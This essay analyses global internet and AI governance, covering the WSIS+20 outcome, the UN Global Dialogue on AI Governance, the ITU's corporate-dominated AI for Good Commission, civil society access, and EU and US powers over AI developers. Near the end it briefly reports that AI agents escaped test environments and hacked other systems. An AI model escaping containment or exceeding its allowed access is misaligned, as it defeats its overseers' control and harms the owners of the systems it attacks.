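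Chami's strongest argument is that there is no reason why a method for managing the internet's "address book" should also decide questions of human rights, security or data flows. ICANN and similar bodies grew out of voluntary work by engineers, with open participation and standards that networks could choose to adopt. Every network operator needs each address to be unique, and all of them lose if the system fails, so they have good reason to cooperate. But a company that collects data across borders may gain from loose rules while the people it collects from lose, and no technical standard can settle that conflict.

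This argument is a reason not to copy ICANN elsewhere, but not a reason to change ICANN itself. The demand for international control is based on a different worry, that the US government could use its jurisdiction over ICANN against other countries.

### The twenty-year review

The WSIS+20 review in December 2025 gave the critics another chance to revive enhanced cooperation. In October, the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Zero draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025) set out the coalition's demands. The table compares some of the main ones with the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which governments adopted on 17 December.

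| What the coalition asked for | What governments adopted |
|---|---|
| A definition of each group's role, issue by issue | The phrase "respective roles and responsibilities", still undefined |
| Recognition of enhanced cooperation as a process distinct from the IGF | A general reaffirmation of enhanced cooperation, with no process to carry it out |
| A global task force of governments and public finance experts to make large digital companies help pay for infrastructure | An internal task force of UN agencies, "within existing resources", due to report in 2027 |
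| Worldwide enforcement of the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights | A call on companies to apply the principles |
| A shared cloud and data facility, or "CERN for AI" | Encouragement for partnerships on AI training and access to computing |
| Sovereign equality of states as a guiding principle | A reaffirmation of sovereign equality |

The IGF did much better. Governments made it a permanent UN forum with its own secretariat and welcomed the Leadership Panel. They also asked it to set up a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". This partly meets the critics' wish for governments to discuss internet policy with each other, but it puts the discussion inside the body the critics wanted to keep separate from policymaking.

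No government asked for a vote, although India found the text not ambitious enough, according to CircleID. A coalition of technical organisations that supports multistakeholder governance welcomed the outcome the next day. The General Assembly scheduled its next high-level review for 2035, so governments may well not formally return to the promise of 2005 until then.

### The 2026 statement on AI

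The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Just before it opened, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, another network of groups from developing countries, issued a joint statement. The two networks said that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" and that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation, published the statement in full. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) also cites a RAND estimate that American language models received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025. Web visits don't include the use of models that people run on their own machines, but both figures suggest a very concentrated industry.

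The statement bases its demands on two arguments that it seldom separates. One is that companies have captured public decisions, and the other is that the world economy leaves poorer countries dependent on richer ones. One way to separate them is to ask whether a demand would still make sense if companies had no influence over public decisions.

The demand closest to the capture argument is for a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations and human rights, adapted to cover AI. If companies weaken the rules they help to write, enforceable duties written by governments are an obvious remedy. The treaty would be useful even without capture, because companies can do harm across borders that no single country's courts can easily reach. But leaving the decision to governments has not produced a treaty quickly. A UN working group of governments has had the task of drafting it since 2014, and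 it was still only a proposal in July 2026.

The statement also calls for a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI that seriously threatens human rights, including remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. This demand rests mainly on an argument about rights. Companies sell many of these systems, but armies, police forces and intelligence agencies are among the main buyers. A moratorium would therefore restrain governments at least as much as companies, and the critics would need governments to agree to it.

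The case for the proposed public computing facility rests mostly on the argument about inequality. The "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, would link research centres through a central hub and give researchers from developing countries access to computing power. A country with few advanced chips would need this help even if every UN body had perfect rules on conflicts of interest. The proposal is also partly related to capture, because a government that depends on a few companies for computing is in a weak position to regulate them. The facility would reduce this dependence but not end it, because it would have to buy its chips from a small number of suppliers.

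The coalitions make two other demands as part of their case about inequality. They want AI cooperation to follow the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which in climate agreements means that richer countries carry more of the burden. They also want each country to be free to set its own rules for data that crosses its borders. A government could use that freedom to develop a local industry, but an authoritarian one could also use it to tighten control over its citizens. This is presumably why the statement pairs it with strong personal data protection.

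The statement includes no specific demand about who should sit in the Global Dialogue, who should pay for it or what interests participants should declare. IT for Change had warned in 2024 that the Compact did not settle who would be represented in this kind of body. Rules on membership, funding and disclosure would cost far less than a computing facility, and they follow more directly from the capture argument than anything the coalitions asked for in July.

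## The case for multistakeholder governance and the evidence from AI bodies

Many defenders of multistakeholder governance helped build the internet or are campaigners for digital rights. They think engineers and campaigners lose the most when governments negotiate alone, and few of them are mainly trying to protect companies.

On 1 July 2024, while governments were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a group of internet technical experts wrote to Guterres and his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024) relied on the record of two standards bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes the protocols that let networks exchange data, and the World Wide Web Consortium writes standards for the web. Both work openly and by consensus, and neither can force anyone to adopt its standards, yet most of the world's population now depends on those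 standards. The signatories thought this method suited the internet because each network joins for its own reasons and nobody controls the whole. They feared that governments could read some proposals for the Compact as a mandate for more central control.

They also accepted that technical design alone cannot deal with abuse, misinformation or inequality, and that governments have to act on them. This makes their case more convincing but also narrower. It defends the way engineers coordinate a network, while Chami objects mainly to using that method for other questions. It also gives little guidance on AI, because a single company trains a commercial AI model, decides who may use it and can withdraw it. Only models that anyone can download resemble the internet in having no single controller, because their developers lose control of them on release.

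The defenders' complaint about procedure applies more widely. In a personal post, *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact*, Mona Gaballa (2024) of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, wrote that people outside government could not readily see the Compact's successive drafts or join many of the informal consultations. She was also disappointed that the final text mentioned enhanced cooperation, a term with no agreed definition. IT for Change disliked the same passage because it gave governments nothing to do. But both groups need to see a draft before they can object to it, so they share an interest in access to the negotiations.

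Some defenders also fear that talks between governments favour censorship. Imad Payande, an internet governance researcher, argued in CircleID's *UN's Global Digital Compact* that a state-led process could give Russia and China a platform for a more controlled internet. He also argued that large companies could cope with a patchwork of national rules, while small ones would struggle. His examples of a fragmenting internet were China's online censorship, which restricts what citizens can read, and the EU's data protection law, which limits what companies may do with people's data. Because he objects to both, his argument is partly one against regulation.

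Campaigners have more practical concerns about whether critics of governments can take part. In April 2026, 32 organisations wrote to the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their letter, *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (Derechos Digitales, 2026), asked for protection against reprisals and intimidation, and for help with visas and travel. Giving every decision to governments does not help an activist from an authoritarian country unless she also has a safe way to be heard.

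### How far companies dominate

Manahan and Kumar's *The Great Takeover* (2021) is the broadest attempt to map who sits on multistakeholder bodies. They catalogued 103 initiatives from 2000 to 2021 in food and agriculture, health, education, the environment and the internet. They recorded 21 items of data on each, including its governing structure, funders and most influential actors. They started from the hypothesis that companies had a growing and dominant role, with the World Economic Forum at the centre, and they wrote openly as activists. They interviewed expert critics but admit in a footnote that they "did not actively reach out" to people who took part in the initiatives. The survey is therefore better evidence of who sat on these bodies than of what they did there.

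Its figures on seats are more mixed than its title suggests. In health, the World Health Organization was mentioned most often as an influential actor (16 times), ahead of the Gates Foundation (13). Neither is a company, though Manahan and Kumar class the foundation as a corporate philanthropy because Bill Gates made his money at Microsoft.

The chapter on the internet covers 21 bodies and 164 influential organisations. Businesses made up 28% of these organisations, the largest share but not a majority. Research institutions made up 20%, international NGOs 15%, UN and other intergovernmental bodies 10%, and the governments and donors of richer countries 7%. Gurumurthy and Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change gave "extensive help" with the chapter, so it is not independent support for IT for Change's case.

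These percentages may understate the companies' influence. Microsoft sat on the governing bodies of nine initiatives and Facebook on those of eight, but each counts only once in the total of 164. A company with nine seats can pursue the same aim in nine places, which few campaign groups can do. Companies also had a leading role, as convenors, hosts or advisers, in 14 of the 21 bodies.

To support their claim of dominance when the figure is only 28%, Manahan and Kumar argue that many of the research institutes and NGOs depend on money from the same companies or from the US government. This is a reasonable suspicion, but they don't show that the money changed what these groups argued for. They are also careless about some of the groups. For instance, they list ARTICLE 19, a free expression organisation with its head office in London, as based in the United States.

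The funding data are similarly limited because the survey counts funders rather than money, so a small grant counts as much as a large one. Of the 73 funders, almost a quarter were richer countries' governments and donors, 16% were companies and 15% were corporate philanthropies. Companies and their philanthropies together outnumbered that first group.

A third of the bodies dealt with cybersecurity and terrorism, and only one with AI. All of them avoided the question of how large platforms profit from the data they collect, which is probably the question that matters most to those companies. But Manahan and Kumar also think governments paid for so many of these bodies because they worried about security, so companies were not the only ones setting the agenda.

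A much clearer case of corporate dominance came in July 2026, when the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched its AI for Good Global Commission. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. The table groups the 44 founding members listed in Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) by their organisation.

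| Type of organisation | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies and investment funds | 27 |
| National governments | 8 |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 6 |
| Non-profits | 2 |
| Industry associations | 1 |

The AI for Good Global Commission's members include senior figures from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but nobody from a university, a trade union or a human rights group. One of the two members from non-profits, Jesper Brodin, chairs The B Team, a network of business leaders. According to its *Strategic Overview*, the commission plans to study how the concentration of computing power and data affects AI's development, although several of its members run companies that benefit from that concentration.

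The ITU modelled the new body on its Broadband Commission, which it runs with UNESCO. Manahan and Kumar objected to that commission in 2021, reporting a belief that its industry members used its recommendations to push their own interests, though they gave no example. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) suggests that the new commission may have most success in bringing AI to the 2.2 billion people without internet access. This is a worthwhile aim that would also bring customers to the telecoms companies on the commission. It is much less clear what the members could agree on when serving the public interest would cost them money.

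The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows that a body can use outside expertise without letting companies or a convenor fill its seats. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The members, drawn from more than 2,600 candidates, serve in a personal capacity, as Guterres explained in his *Statement by the Secretary-General*. Those from the private sector therefore do not represent their employers. The panel writes an annual scientific assessment and leaves policy to governments, so its role is consultation rather than multistakeholder governance.

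Payande had warned in his essay that an intergovernmental process for creating the panel would put politics before technical expertise. The choice of co-chairs counts against that prediction. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists them as Yoshua Bengio, the world's most cited computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

### What a seat is worth

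The international AI summits are a good test of whether access brings influence, because civil society's access grew from one to the next. Governments held them at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how civil society's role changed. Few campaigners attended Bletchley. Paris had a steering committee and working groups with outside members, but restricted entry to the main summit. In New Delhi, the Indian government opened the event to the public, set up expert groups and put civil society sessions on the official programme.

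Hickok and colleagues found that this did little to connect those sessions with the decisions. The organisers kept civil society out on the day Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, spoke to heads of state and senior executives. More than 90 countries signed the summit's declaration, which endorsed multistakeholder cooperation but made only voluntary commitments and set up no way of tracking them. Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite campaigners to speak but leave them out of setting the agenda.

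This criticism is more credible because it comes from supporters of the multistakeholder model. Two of the four authors work for the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human rights groups, and the authors ran their own event in New Delhi. Their account partly supports Gleckman's view that the convenor holds most of the power. But the convenor in New Delhi was an elected government, which decided to admit the executives and exclude the campaigners, so leaving such meetings to states would not have changed who was admitted.

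Civil society groups objected to having almost no seats on the ITU's commission. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published their *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* on 9 July 2026, the day after the commission first met. In it, they asked for independent civil society and academic members and a regular way to contribute to the commission's work. More than 45 organisations and experts supported the letter, according to ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026).

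The ITU does not appear to have replied in public. Its press release of 10 July, *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026), praised the commission's first meeting and did not mention the letter. At the end of June, the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* page listed civil society among the groups whose leaders the commission brought together. By 19 August, the commission had removed the words "civil society" and added that new commissioners "are set to join". The new description is more accurate. The promise of new members could be a response to the letter, but the ITU gave no reason for either change.

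The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gave civil society much more opportunity to participate. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, held months of consultations before the July meeting, asking participants how it should work as well as what it should discuss. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more of them than any other kind of stakeholder. The meeting opened with the Scientific Panel's preliminary report, and its four themes were the opportunities of AI, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights. On the second day, Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications spoke in the segment for governments (*APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, 2026).

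In their April letter, the 32 organisations asked that speakers from outside government get at least half of the time, in sessions where they and the governments could answer each other. They don't seem to have got such an exchange. On 31 July, five civil society coalitions published their assessment in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They called the Dialogue an important start and praised the co-chairs, but said that governments and other participants had few chances to engage directly and that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part. They also asked the organisers to confirm speakers properly and announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead, which suggests that the preparations were rather disorganised.

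Aneja and Gupta doubted that better sessions would be enough, since the Dialogue has no authority to turn what people say into commitments. They also noted that the Dialogue rarely identified who was responsible for the harms it discussed and largely left out military AI and domestic surveillance. Governments are the main users of AI in both fields, so corporate influence probably does not explain the omission. The United States took little or no part, though it is home to most of the leading AI companies.

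The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, which could make attendance harder. Campaigners had asked for "inclusive and safe venues such as Geneva" in Derechos Digitales' 2025 *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue*. The five coalitions now want the UN to help participants from poorer countries with visas.

### How far the two camps differ

IT for Change signed both the April letter to the co-chairs and the July letter to the ITU, alongside groups that have long defended the multistakeholder model. Its coalition, the Global Digital Justice Forum, was one of the five that assessed the Dialogue. The ITU letter is the most surprising of these because its signatories credit WSIS with making the multistakeholder model "a defining principle of Internet governance", while IT for Change has long argued that WSIS gave policymaking to governments.

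Groups that sign a joint letter rarely agree with every sentence in it, but that does not easily explain why IT for Change joined a request for seats on an ITU commission where companies hold most of the places. Manahan and Kumar argue that civil society members give multistakeholder bodies political legitimacy. By that argument, IT for Change should have asked the ITU to close the commission, as it asked Guterres in 2021 to drop his high-level body.

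The most likely explanation is that the commission only gives advice. Chami wants civil society to be present while governments decide, and a seat on an advisory body is compatible with that. Both camps therefore want much the same from consultation: early access to drafts, independent members and an account of what happened to their suggestions.

The two sides still disagree about whether companies should have a role in decisions. In the Global Digital Rights Coalition's *GDRC Statement Joint Submission to the AI Global Dialogue* (2026), 25 organisations asked for a "truly multistakeholder approach" to the Dialogue's outcomes as well as its working methods. IT for Change objects to giving companies that kind of role. But the coalition may also be moving closer to IT for Change's position. It helped to write the July assessment, which called for binding standards of public accountability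 for everyone who develops, sells or uses AI. Only governments can make such standards law, though companies can help to draft them.

### Who can bind an AI company

None of these forums can compel companies to act, but a few governments now can. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The Next Web reported that month that a fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

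The European Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests, so it isn't yet certain how far even these powers extend.

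The United States acted faster and with less legal basis. A June 2026 executive order set out a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

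No multistakeholder body has had such an effect on an AI developer. But in November The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. People outside the government cannot easily check how it decides which models to hold back. A hospital in Nairobi that lost access to a model because of an American export order would have no more chance of being heard than the groups that Gleckman complains were not invited. The EU's rules are better in this respect because an elected parliament and member governments adopted them in public, but people outside the EU had no vote on them.

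Companies can also influence the governments that regulate them. Manahan and Kumar themselves argue that the interests of the US government and large American technology companies align. If they are right, the US government could still represent those companies fairly well after they lost their seats, as Gleckman recommends. The critics' case for multilateral decisions therefore depends on other governments being powerful enough to resist the United States.

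Most governments don't have enough market power on their own to influence AI companies. El Salvador co-chaired the Global Dialogue and Rwanda's president co-chairs the ITU's commission, but losing either country's market would barely affect an AI company. Estonia, the Dialogue's other co-chair, has even fewer people than El Salvador, but it shares in the EU's power to fine that company or shut it out of a market of about 450 million people. Other small countries could pool their markets in the same way, without waiting for the whole UN to agree.
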